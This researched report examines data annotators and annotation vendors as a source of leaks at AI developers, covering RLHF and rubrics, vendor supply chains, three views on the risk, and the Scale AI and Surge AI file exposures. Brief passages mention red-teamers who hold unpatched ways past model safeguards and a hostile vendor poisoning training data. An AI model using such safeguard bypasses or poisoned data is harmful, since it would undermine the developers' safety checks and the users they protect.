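# Data annotators and human-feedback contractors as a source of leaks at AI developers

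## What data annotators do and what they get to see

Data annotators are paid to label data or to write, rate and correct the outputs of AI models. AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta buy much of this work from outside firms called data vendors, which recruit large numbers of people on short contracts. As a result, people the developer has never met read the outputs of its unreleased models, instructions it treats as confidential and, on some projects, its users' conversations. Some of this material has leaked. Journalists have published parts of it, thieves have copied some from a vendor, and vendors have left some of it open on the web. How serious these leaks are depends on what the workers do and what they can see.

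### How an annotator's work enters a model

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It can then continue any passage, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings and graded tasks to shape how the model behaves. Annotators supply much of that material, and their judgments of model outputs are called human feedback.

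Take one question that a user might type: *Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?*

An annotator may start by writing the answer that the chatbot ought to give. If someone asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, a good answer would warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure drugs, ask which tablets the person takes, and suggest talking to a pharmacist. The developer gathers thousands of these question-and-answer pairs and trains the model further on them, a process called supervised fine-tuning. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the model more likely to produce each word of the written answer.

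Writing is slow, and judging goes faster. In a preference comparison the model produces two answers and the annotator picks the better one, often adding a reason. Say answer A is a cheerful yes and answer B contains the warning, and the annotator picks B. From a large pile of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

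P(annotator prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If B scores one point more than A, the formula gives B a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices. The main model then answers many more questions, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

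A single score does not show why one answer beat another. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this as the main reason for turning to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading answers to one task. For the ibuprofen question, it might give 5 points for the warning, 3 for asking which tablets the person takes, 2 for mentioning a pharmacist, and minus 4 for advice to stop the prescribed drug. An answer that gives the warning and mentions a pharmacist but doesn't ask about the tablets earns 7 of 10 possible points, and the training program can use 0.7 as the reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up points like this as a common method and proposes a statistical replacement.

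Rubrics suit work that no program can check automatically, such as medical advice or a legal memo. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested them in medicine and science, where they clearly outperformed rewards based on an overall rating for each answer. They also save labour, because a person writes each rubric once and another model, the judge, checks every answer against it during training. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, all curated by experts, to train a small open model. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, and the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

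A rubric is therefore more sensitive than a tick beside answer B, which is only one data point in a very large data set. Any developer can use a prompt and its rubric to train a model, even without the rest of the data set.

Developers use the same materials for testing. They keep some prompts out of training and grade the trained model on them. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health questions with rubrics written by software, then tested it on 500 others with rubrics written by experts, so the test still relied on human judgment. If test questions leak and get into training data, a high score on them no longer means much.

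Guidelines are written instructions for every annotator on a project, unlike a rubric, which covers one task. They define what counts as a good answer, including the right tone and length and which requests the model should refuse.

The tasks have become more elaborate. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a worker's account, describes writing questions that the current model gets wrong; half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's prompts. Vendors now also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent attempts a job and is rewarded for doing it properly. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that the vendor Surge AI was marketing these as its biggest product by August 2026, and that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in one year.

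### From developer to worker

In the simplest chain, a developer hires a vendor and the vendor employs the workers. Meta had this arrangement until April 2026 with Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a former Sama worker says she checked in with a biometric scan at the start of a night shift and then worked entirely in Meta's own software, apart from Sama's time tracking.

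Other vendors run online platforms and pay independent contractors by the task or the hour. Scale AI owns one called Outlier. Surge AI recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Contrary Research reports that Surge's contractors work from home on their own devices, rather than in a guarded office like those in Nairobi. Arends describes longer chains, in which contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a labour advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers and found that they were also employed through "complex webs of contractors".

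Each extra company in the contracting chain adds another set of staff, accounts and stored files, and the developer may know little about the companies further down.

Nobody has a full count of the firms involved. The most careful attempt is Silva's March 2026 review of public sources for the Dutch nonprofit research centre SOMO. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found almost 500 companies in the business database Crunchbase that collect and label data for AI, and linked at least 30 of these intermediaries to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon apparently used 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, since Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 to say which annotation services they used. The figure of almost 500 also covers a lot of work unrelated to chatbots, such as labelling street scenes for self-driving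 cars, so the number of firms that handle unreleased language models must be much smaller. Contrary Research describes that part of the market as concentrated in a handful of vendors.

Those few are very large. Surge draws on more than a million gig workers in 50 countries. Mercor, a vendor that specialises in professionals, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The company says its wider network has over five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but being in the network doesn't mean someone has ever opened a confidential task. The 30,000 figure is the better guide to how many people see task material at Mercor on a given day.

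Estimates of the market's value are much less reliable. Contrary Research cites a forecast of $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026, but two companies together already exceed that. Mercor reached a gross annual rate of $2 billion in the middle of the year, and Handshake, a student recruiting network that moved into the business in 2025, reached $1 billion.

### What reaches the screen

The table gives the usual pattern. Projects differ, and one person may do several of these jobs within a month.

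| Worker | What the task shows | What it can reveal about plans |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller of images, video or speech | Recordings, sometimes from users' own devices; labelling guidelines; often the developer's internal software | Devices and features in development |
| Writer of model answers | Prompts, guidelines, sample answers | Subjects and languages the developer wants to improve |
| Rater who compares or scores outputs | Prompts, guidelines, outputs of current and unreleased versions | How a coming version behaves |
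| Reader of user chats | Real conversations, the chatbot's replies, guidelines | Habits the developer wants to correct |
| Expert contractor who writes rubrics | Prompts, rubrics, ideal answers, questions the model still fails | Professions whose work the developer wants to automate |
| Red-teamer, who attacks the model to find its weak points | Harmful outputs, the prompts that produced them, safety guidelines | Gaps in the safeguards |
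| Builder of reinforcement learning environments | Simulated software, task files, grading rules | Jobs the developer wants its next agents to do |
| Vendor's project manager (not an annotator) | Most of the above for a whole project, plus the client's name and deadlines | Size and timing of the developer's orders |

Raters often read outputs from models that the public cannot yet use, because preference comparisons teach a model most when the answers come from that model or a close relative. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian article describing thousands of raters who check whether each new version of a chatbot gives safe responses. In a passage that ConductAtlas quotes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial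 testing as work for people it engages through data platforms.

Annotators who do adversarial testing learn unusually sensitive information. Surge AI says in its account of its work for Anthropic that its annotators attack Anthropic's current defences to find holes that need patching. Until a hole is patched, the annotator who found it knows a way past the safeguards that isn't public.

Only some projects give annotators real user conversations, but *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI has been hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate ChatGPT conversations. By 2019, contractors for Apple and Amazon were already listening to recordings from the voice assistants Siri and Alexa (Fortune, 2025).

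Product plans are harder to hide than any document, because recruiters have to tell candidates which skills the work requires. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard School music students to teach a model to compose, and with former investment bankers to train models for entry-level Wall Street work. Those skills make the intended products easy to guess. Instructions to workers can reveal just as much. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their jobs, each with the original request from a manager or client. This points fairly plainly to agents for office work. The files may also contain the secrets of uninvolved companies, and OpenAI told contributors to remove proprietary and personal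 details before uploading them.

### What annotators normally do not see

Annotators do not see the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, remove its safeguards by further training, or pass it on. Annotators do not need the weights for their work. The model runs on the developer's servers, and they type a prompt or open a task in a browser and receive text. The Sama employees worked in Meta's own software, which gives access to an interface but not to the files behind it. Surge, a vendor, describes a similar setup in which Anthropic connects its own tools to Surge's interfaces. Prompts, answers and ratings can then travel back and forth while the model stays where it is.

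Annotators normally can't see the training code or the full data set either, and they rarely learn how the developer weighed their ratings against other workers' or whether it used them at all. Many do not know who the developer is. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found platforms advertising projects under nicknames, very commonly with no information about the final client. A vendor's managers see more than annotators do, and its file storage may hold the guidelines, tasks and finished work of many projects, so a leak from that storage could expose far more than a single annotator could remember.

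### How material gets out

Material from annotation projects leaves the chain by five main routes:

- A vendor carelessly leaves project files where anyone who finds the link can open them (an exposure).
- Intruders break into a vendor's systems and copy what is there (a theft), as happened at Mercor in March 2026.
- A vendor's loyalties change, which is reportedly what Google feared when it cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of the firm in June 2025.
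- Workers share tasks and instructions informally, for instance in the online groups that Dias joined, where they help one another to complete the work.
- Someone with access deliberately passes material to a journalist, an official or a competitor (a disclosure).

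## Three views of annotators as a leak risk

People who follow the industry disagree about how much these leaks matter. Some see annotation work as a dangerous gap in AI developers' defences (the security view). Others think the secrecy around the work does more harm than the leaks (the public-interest view). A third view, which few people argue openly, is that most of what leaks matters little to anyone (the low-value view). These views overlap, since someone can worry about a stolen archive of rubrics and still think that an annotator should be free to name the client.

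### The security view

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from data that experts write to order.
2. The vendors that supply this data also learn how their clients train models and what they are trying to improve.
3. A handful of vendors work for most of the leading developers, so one break-in can expose several rivals at once.
4. Vendors guard what they hold less well than developers guard their own systems.
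5. Capable competitors, above all in China, want the material and would use it.

If all of this is true, a developer's vendor is the best target for anyone who wants the developer's training methods, and developers and governments cannot leave the vendor's security to the vendor alone.

Much of this case comes from *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* by Kannegieter, a Yale law student who had worked at an AI startup. The newsletter ChinaTalk published it in April 2026, shortly after the theft at Mercor. Kannegieter notes that models still struggle in fields where they have little training data. Developers have already used most of the web, so for fields such as radiology or corporate law they have to commission new data from experts through firms such as Mercor and Surge AI. These firms therefore hold data that took a very large investment to produce, and he calls them a possible "weak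 link" through which an outsider could copy it. He also fears that developers will have less reason to pay for good datasets if competitors can benefit from stolen copies.

Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, put the point more strongly in a post that ajing (2026) quotes. He wrote that state-of-the-art training data from every major lab was now available to China, and he called this "Billions and billions of value and a major national security issue." The blogger adds that the risk was concentrated in one vendor, because Mercor's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and six of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies, which otherwise had no computer systems in common.

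Tan's post claims more than the evidence supported at the time. Kannegieter, writing in the same month, acknowledged that nobody outside knew how much annotated data or process knowledge the thieves had taken, as opposed to files about the experts. He made a more modest claim that is easier to defend than Tan's: what the thieves took mattered less than their showing that such a theft was possible, because others would now try.

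Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, reached a similar conclusion six months before the Mercor theft. She is policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. She argues that successful vendors work alongside the client during training, rather than just delivering a dataset, and help build the systems that feed the model the right data at the right time. Their staff therefore learn a good deal about models in development and which abilities the developer wants to improve. A foreign competitor could get this knowledge by investing in the vendor, without having to break in.

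Hovde also warns that a vendor under a rival government's control could slip faulty examples into the training data (data poisoning) or withhold data that American developers had come to depend on. These dangers have little to do with leaks, but they give a government a second reason to care who owns the vendors.

To reduce these risks, Hovde wants foreign investors in American annotation companies to have to notify CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. She doesn't want to close the market, and she thinks it healthy for developers to buy from foreign vendors that have a reputation to protect. Kannegieter wants federal agencies to share intelligence about threats with important vendors, test their systems and help them after a break-in, much as the National Security Agency already offers security services to military contractors. He also concludes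 that export controls on computing hardware matter more if competitors can steal the data.

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, considers vendors' ordinary data sales part of the problem. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies "package up our best human expertise and sell it" to firms with ties to the Chinese military. He wants vendors to choose between those sales and US government contracts.

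Hovde, Kannegieter and McCaul worry much more about annotation companies than about annotators, who hardly appear in their accounts. In Hovde's paper the secrets go to an investor, in Kannegieter's essay to a gang of hackers, and in McCaul's complaint to a paying customer. None of their remedies requires workers to keep anything confidential.

The weakest premise is that vendors have worse defences than developers. Neither Hovde nor Kannegieter compares the two, and a break-in at Mercor doesn't show that a developer's defences would have held. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the developers are extremely insecure themselves, and points out that in July the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. If Harjas is right, a foreign intelligence service has little need to go through a vendor,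 because it can steal the developer's secrets directly. Less skilled attackers may still find the vendor an easier target, and a developer that repaired its own defences could still be exposed through its vendors.

The evidence about competitors is indirect too. Kannegieter relies on Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek, had trained models on Claude's outputs on a large scale (a practice called distillation). A company willing to do that might well want stolen expert data, but this is only evidence of motive and doesn't show that anyone used the Mercor files.

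### The public-interest view

Joan Kinyua is the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, which represents data workers in Kenya. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, she describes workers who had nobody to complain to when a month's pay did not arrive. She says a 2024 Kenyan law lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. She also recalls that Meta, in a case that was still ongoing, argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it had not registered there.

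The remaining option is publicity. She advises workers, "If it's Meta you're speaking about, name them," because companies hate bad press about their products. A worker who has signed an NDA takes a legal risk by following this advice, and one who knows the client only by a codename can't follow it.

The general argument has four premises:

1. Annotators know things that the public has good reason to want to know, such as how vendors treat them, how carefully anyone checks a chatbot's answers, and who reads users' conversations.
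2. Almost nobody else outside the companies sees these things.
3. Courts and complaint procedures often fail to reach the developer at the top of the contracting chain, but bad publicity does reach it.
4. Secrecy rules discourage annotators from talking about any of this, whether or not a project contains something a competitor could use.

On this view, secrecy mostly protects companies from criticism, and the public loses more from the silence than developers lose from the leaks.

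The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity supports the first premise. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents received pay for that time. Other findings also concern anyone who uses the product. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and among those who worked to a time target, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

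A developer can truthfully report that human reviewers checked its model without mentioning that some of them lacked both the training and the time to do it well. Someone who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets would want to know that, and the reviewers are best placed to reveal it. A union and an advocacy group with a cause to argue ran the survey, and 160 people can't give a reliable industry-wide rate. But even if the true rate of inadequate training were half what the survey found, it would be of public interest.

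AWU-CWA and TechEquity ask companies to let workers organise and bargain without fear of violating restrictive NDAs. Part of their argument is that workers with so little control over their work produce less and make AI systems riskier.

Privacy also supports the argument. Cox relied on leaked documents to describe the OpenAI project in which contractors read ChatGPT conversations, and the people whose conversations they read had no way to examine the project themselves. Meanwhile, companies can watch their annotators closely. In October, Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* (2026) reported accusations that Scale AI had spied on the people who train AI for it. Kinyua complains that information travels in only one direction, and says, "I want to know who I'm working for."

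Kannegieter sets aside the personal data of Mercor's contractors, which reportedly included Social Security numbers, to concentrate on competition with China, though he says the personal data matters too. To a contractor whose Social Security number is in the stolen files, the theft of that number probably matters most.

The case for disclosure justifies only some leaks. An annotator doesn't need to copy any prompts to describe low pay, poor training or a project that involves reading private chats. Publishing a rubric or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would seldom help expose such problems. Defenders of disclosure can answer that reporters and officials often want documents before they believe a worker, and Cox's story shows why. The line between justified and unjustified leaks is hard to draw because a document that proves a privacy violation may also contain instructions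 the developer has a fair reason to protect.

Whether to disclose the client's name is an even harder question. Kinyua wants it disclosed for accountability. A developer can reply that an attacker who knows which vendor it uses also knows which company to break into.

Kinyua's claim that naming and shaming has worked also needs more support, because the published interview contains no example of a company that changed its practice as a result.

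### The low-value view

Hardly anyone defends this view under their own name, and it's easy to see why. Vendors sell their data as precious. Developers pay heavily for it and would rather not tell competitors which parts they could live without. A vendor that told its clients not to worry about leaks would soon have fewer clients. Workers' advocates have little to gain either, because annotators bargain better if their work is valuable. The case therefore has to come from remarks that people made for other purposes, and from the way the market behaves:

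1. Leaked material goes out of date quickly.
2. Most leaks contain only a small part of a project.
3. A competitor can buy or produce something similar by legal means.
4. Strict secrecy makes annotation slower and worse.

If so, most leaks do little damage, and developers pay too high a price to prevent them.

The point about age is partly right. Once the next version of a model can answer the questions that experts wrote to defeat the current one, the developer has much less use for them. But a competitor that obtains the leaked questions may still find them useful if its own model is some months behind.

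Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* makes the most useful remark on partial leaks. It argues that the scarce resource in this business is "reliable human judgment packaged into a repeatable operating system," rather than workers' time. Somebody has to decide who is qualified to judge an answer, how much disagreement among the judges is acceptable, which examples are too easy, and which results should go into training and which into testing. Any developer could pay a physician to write another rubric like the ibuprofen one, but it takes an organisation to commission thousands of them in dozens of professions and know which ones to throw away.

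Buteau's argument suggests that a few tasks in a worker's screenshots give away very little, but that a vendor's internal files could give away a great deal because they record the organisation's methods. Buteau doesn't conclude that leaks are harmless, and notes that buyers have begun to put more weight on a vendor's security and neutrality, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought leaks were trivial.

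The strongest support for the third premise is that Chinese labs already buy data services from American firms. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate relayed by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). In late November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and win more clients there, including Chinese developers. A lab that can order expert data tailored to its own model's weaknesses from an American vendor has less reason to want another company's old files.

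Yet the same purchases also count against the view, because buyers would not spend half a billion dollars a year on worthless material. The spending shows that a competitor can replace some of what leaks, but it has to pay to do so, and a thief does not. Vendors also do not necessarily sell new clients what they made for earlier ones. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive replied that these customers brought in less than 1 percent of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. All three men have money at stake in the dispute, but if he is right, what Chinese labs can buy from Mercor differs from what a thief could find in its storage.

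Mercor's growth since the March theft is only weak evidence for the low-value view. The company said that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue despite the theft, according to Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026). Kannegieter gave its value as $10 billion in April, and by November a funding round had put it at $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). But if a theft helps a developer's competitors, most of the loss falls on the developer, not the vendor. Mercor's growth shows that developers still need expert data badly, and they might keep buying it from a vendor even after a leak there had seriously harmed them.

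The fourth premise, that secrecy makes the work worse, has the most explicit support, though it comes from people who hold the other two views. Kinyua says that she "might have better feedback" if developers told her what the technology was for. She describes a colleague at an organisation called Tech for Animals who, unlike most data workers, learns the AI's purpose and takes part in decisions. Hovde's account of vendors working closely with their clients implies something similar, because the closeness that worries her is also how clients get the right data. Neither Kinyua nor Hovde measured how secrecy affects the work.

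### How developers have treated the risk

How developers handle vendors reveals more than their general descriptions of the work. For instance, the passage on human reviewers in a public Anthropic notice on model training describes the method but not its risks. Amazon, Google and Meta have refused to name their annotation services. This fits the security view, since a list of vendors would help attackers, but it fits the public-interest view equally well, since a list would also help critics.

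Their dealings with vendors are easier to interpret. Kannegieter notes that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of the theft, reportedly because it feared for secrets about how it develops its products. Google reportedly cut ties with Scale AI when Meta bought its stake. Both companies gave up a working supplier at short notice, and the inconvenience of doing so suggests that the fear was real.

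Developers appear less strict with other companies' secrets than with their own. When contractors uploaded files from their jobs, OpenAI left it to them to remove other companies' secrets.

### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is over five questions. Four are largely factual, and the one about NDAs is partly a matter of values.

1. Who leaks? Hovde and Kannegieter worry about investors and hackers, while an NDA restrains the individual worker. If most of the damage comes from thefts and from vendors' carelessness, tighter rules for annotators will do little to reduce it. If workers pass on a lot of sensitive material themselves, the security view needs to say more about them than its holders have so far.

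2. What is the material worth? The answer probably differs between one annotator's screenshots and a vendor's whole archive. It also depends on who receives the material, since a developer that is months behind can use things the leader has finished with.

3. Can developers keep workers from knowing what they are working on? They can split up tasks and hide the name of the model. This helps only if annotators can't guess the answer from the work itself, and it has a cost if people judge answers worse when they don't know what the answers are for. For Kinyua the ignorance is itself one of the harms.

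4. Should NDAs bind annotators, and on which subjects? Few people would defend an annotator who sold an unpatched way around a model's safeguards. Few would defend an agreement that stopped someone from reporting unpaid wages. The dispute is about what lies between, such as the client's name, the guidelines, and evidence that contractors read private conversations.

5. Do better-paid workers leak less? Someone on a good wage has more to lose and perhaps less of a grievance. But the best-paid annotators are usually experts, who see more valuable material and understand it better, so a developer that pays more may get fewer leaks and worse ones.

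## Project files that vendors left open to anyone

In the summer of 2025, reporters from Business Insider and the magazine Inc. read confidential project files from Scale AI and Surge AI. The files were in Google's online storage, under a setting that lets anyone with the web address open them. On an annotation project, the vendor's staff normally manage the files and choose that setting. These cases therefore point first to managers as the source of the leaks, although somebody still had to pass on the addresses.

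### Scale AI's Google Docs

Business Insider reviewed 85 Google Docs, containing thousands of pages, from Scale's work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Ticong's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025) summarises the documents.

At least seven of the files were confidential instruction manuals for Google. They described faults in Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors should correct them. Scale had removed Google's name from some files but left its branding on others, so workers could identify the client despite the codename. The Meta files included labelled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive it should sound. Other files described at least ten projects for xAI. One, Project Xylophone, included 700 prompts meant to improve the model's conversation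 on a wide range of subjects.

Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024. If the manuals dated from before then, they had stayed open for well over a year after anyone needed them in that form.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, which created a risk separate from leaks. An outsider could have changed the definition of a good answer, and annotators would have followed the new wording until somebody noticed. There is no sign that anyone tried this, and Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, so Scale could have reversed the changes once it knew. But Hovde's worry about a hostile owner slipping bad examples into training data seems a little less far-fetched when a stranger could have edited the instructions.

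Scale's own contractors had the clearest grievance. Spreadsheets listed thousands of them, with private Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". TechBriefly (2025) adds that pay details were also open. A fraudster could have used these files to write an email about a real pay dispute, apparently from Scale, that would fool most people. Contractors' NDAs would not have prevented the exposure, because Scale itself had left the files open.

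Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public document sharing from its systems for all users. The change was overdue, but making it so abruptly probably hurts workers too. If existing links stop working, a contractor in the middle of a task can't look up the rules for it. They can guess and risk a "low quality" label, or wait for someone to restore their access and lose money if they are paid by the task.

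### Google, Bard and ChatGPT

Business Insider had already published a story from Scale's files on June 13, which embarrassed Google, the client, more than Scale. According to Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, Scale's contractors had generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's, and used the comparison to bring Bard's answers up to at least the same standard. Managers acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers were better formatted and had more interesting facts, and they offered a 15 percent bonus for responses that beat ChatGPT's.

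OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to train competing models. Scale replied that it "did not, and does not, use ChatGPT responses to train Gemini or any models", and that the documents showed side-by-side evaluations of a kind common in the industry.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a contractor asks each chatbot about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and only ChatGPT gives the warning. The contractor then writes a better answer for Bard that includes the warning. None of ChatGPT's text enters Google's training data, so Scale's denial is true, but Bard has still improved because the contractor read ChatGPT's answer. Whether that counts as using the output to train a rival model is a legal question, and OpenAI would presumably interpret its terms more strictly than Scale does.

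The flat denial has another problem. Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme for training Google's systems that was supposed to use experts in each field. According to the technology site Futurism, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. Unless Scale caught all the GPT-generated text, some of OpenAI's output may have reached Google's data through workers cutting corners, without either company wanting it there.

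It is not publicly known how Inc. and Business Insider got the documents behind these two stories. The documents may have come through open links or from an insider.

### Surge AI's list of websites

A month after the Scale story, Business Insider found the same lapse at Surge. The main document was a spreadsheet of websites that workers could use, or had to avoid, while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used*, it was in a larger set of Google Drive files about Surge's work for Anthropic, all open to anyone with the link. The work described there included making the model sound more human, keeping it from making offensive statements and getting it to cite documents more accurately.

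The permitted list had more than 120 sites. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used* (Price, 2025) mentions ten American universities, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and a list of United Nations treaties. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that more than 50 sites were off limits, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

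Tom's Guide considers copyright or licensing the most likely reason for the bans, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. Three of them, the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar, told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their data. Perhaps whoever wrote the list considered which owners were likely to sue.

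This case is a good example for the public-interest view. Three institutions and their readers learned that a vendor was sending workers to their pages to improve a commercial product, which they probably would not have learned otherwise. The list contained no user conversations and no way around a safeguard.

Anthropic said Surge had written the document without its involvement. It said it hadn't known of the document until that day and couldn't vouch for the contents. Surge declined to comment on that point. It said it restricts documents by project and access level "where possible". Surge locked the files soon after Business Insider contacted it.

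If Anthropic's account is right, developers will find this kind of leak hard to prevent. A developer can track the guidelines it sends to a vendor, but it has no record of the spreadsheets, summaries and cheat sheets that the vendor's managers then write for the project, and these can also reveal a good deal about it. Auditing the vendor's storage would help, but the auditors would need access to files about other clients, or someone at the vendor would have to sort the files first.

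### The safety guidelines

A week before the spreadsheet story, Inc. reported on another Surge document, a set of safety guidelines for chatbots. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists the article, by Sam Blum, as *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*. The guidelines cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content, mostly through examples.

Futurism reports several rules about what a chatbot may answer. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people want to push an agenda on everyone, but it may tell a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put anyone at risk. It should not answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unguarded entrances. Similar distinctions apply to 3D-printed guns.

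Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research," but someone had updated it in July 2024, only a year before Inc. found it. Surge may have written the guidelines much earlier and kept revising them, though people don't usually revise a document they no longer need. Even if Surge is right on both points, abandoned research files are the kind that stay open for years, because nobody is responsible for them any more.

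### Why vendors share by link

The owner of a Google Drive file can share it with named people or groups, who must sign in to open it, or with anyone who has the link. The link contains a long string of random characters that a stranger is very unlikely to guess, so the file feels private. But the link works like a password, and everyone who receives it can copy it into an email or a group chat.

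A project manager at a vendor has strong reasons to share files by open link rather than restrict them to a list of names. Surge had only around 110 employees in 2025, or one for roughly every 9,000 of its gig workers. Only a fraction of those workers are active at any time, but they come and go constantly, they sign in with personal email addresses, and a new project may need several hundred of them by the next morning. With a list of names, the manager has to collect the addresses, correct the mistyped ones and answer messages from people who can't get in. An open link can be sent to everyone in one message. A manager who uses one meets the deadline, and any harm falls mostly on the client and on the workers named in the files. Contractors who spoke to Business Insider called Scale's arrangement "incredibly janky", and they seem to have been describing how the company normally worked.

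Developers make this mistake too. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left material about an unreleased model in a publicly accessible data store. Fortune also noted that in 2018 Apple revealed the names of upcoming iPhones through a file on its own website, and that Google has accidentally put internal documentation at public addresses. These cases weaken, but don't overturn, the security view's premise that vendors guard secrets less well than developers do. Scale left dozens of files for three clients open, which looks more like a habit than a single misconfigured data store does.

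### What named access, expiry and logs would change

Vendors could fix this by giving each worker individual access. Managing that by hand would bring back all the work that the shared link avoided, so a vendor would need to tie file permissions to the project roster. Each worker's account would gain access to the project's folder on joining the project and lose it on leaving. A forwarded link would then not work for anyone who isn't on the roster. Setting this up takes some engineering work, and some workers will lose access by mistake.

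If permission to read a manual expires after, say, 90 days unless a manager renews it, access to files from finished projects ends without anyone having to remember them. This would apply to documents like Google's Bard manuals and Surge's safety guidelines, but it wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

An access log records who opened a file, though it doesn't keep anyone out. People can use an open link without signing in, so the owner may have no name to look up afterwards. If Scale had required named accounts and kept a log, it could have told Google which accounts opened the seven manuals and when.

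Telling staff to be careful costs less than any of these measures but doesn't seem to work very well. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, warns its employees against sharing files with "anyone with the link". It repeats the advice in annual training that everyone must take to keep access to the agency's systems, according to its Office of Inspector General. Even so, the office's *Alert Memorandum* reports that auditors found sensitive documents that every user of the agency's Google Drive could open, including contractors with no need to see them. In October 2026, the office again reported that the agency exposed protected files to staff and contractors, according to Law360's *GSA's Google Drive Left Sensitive Files Exposed, Report Says*.

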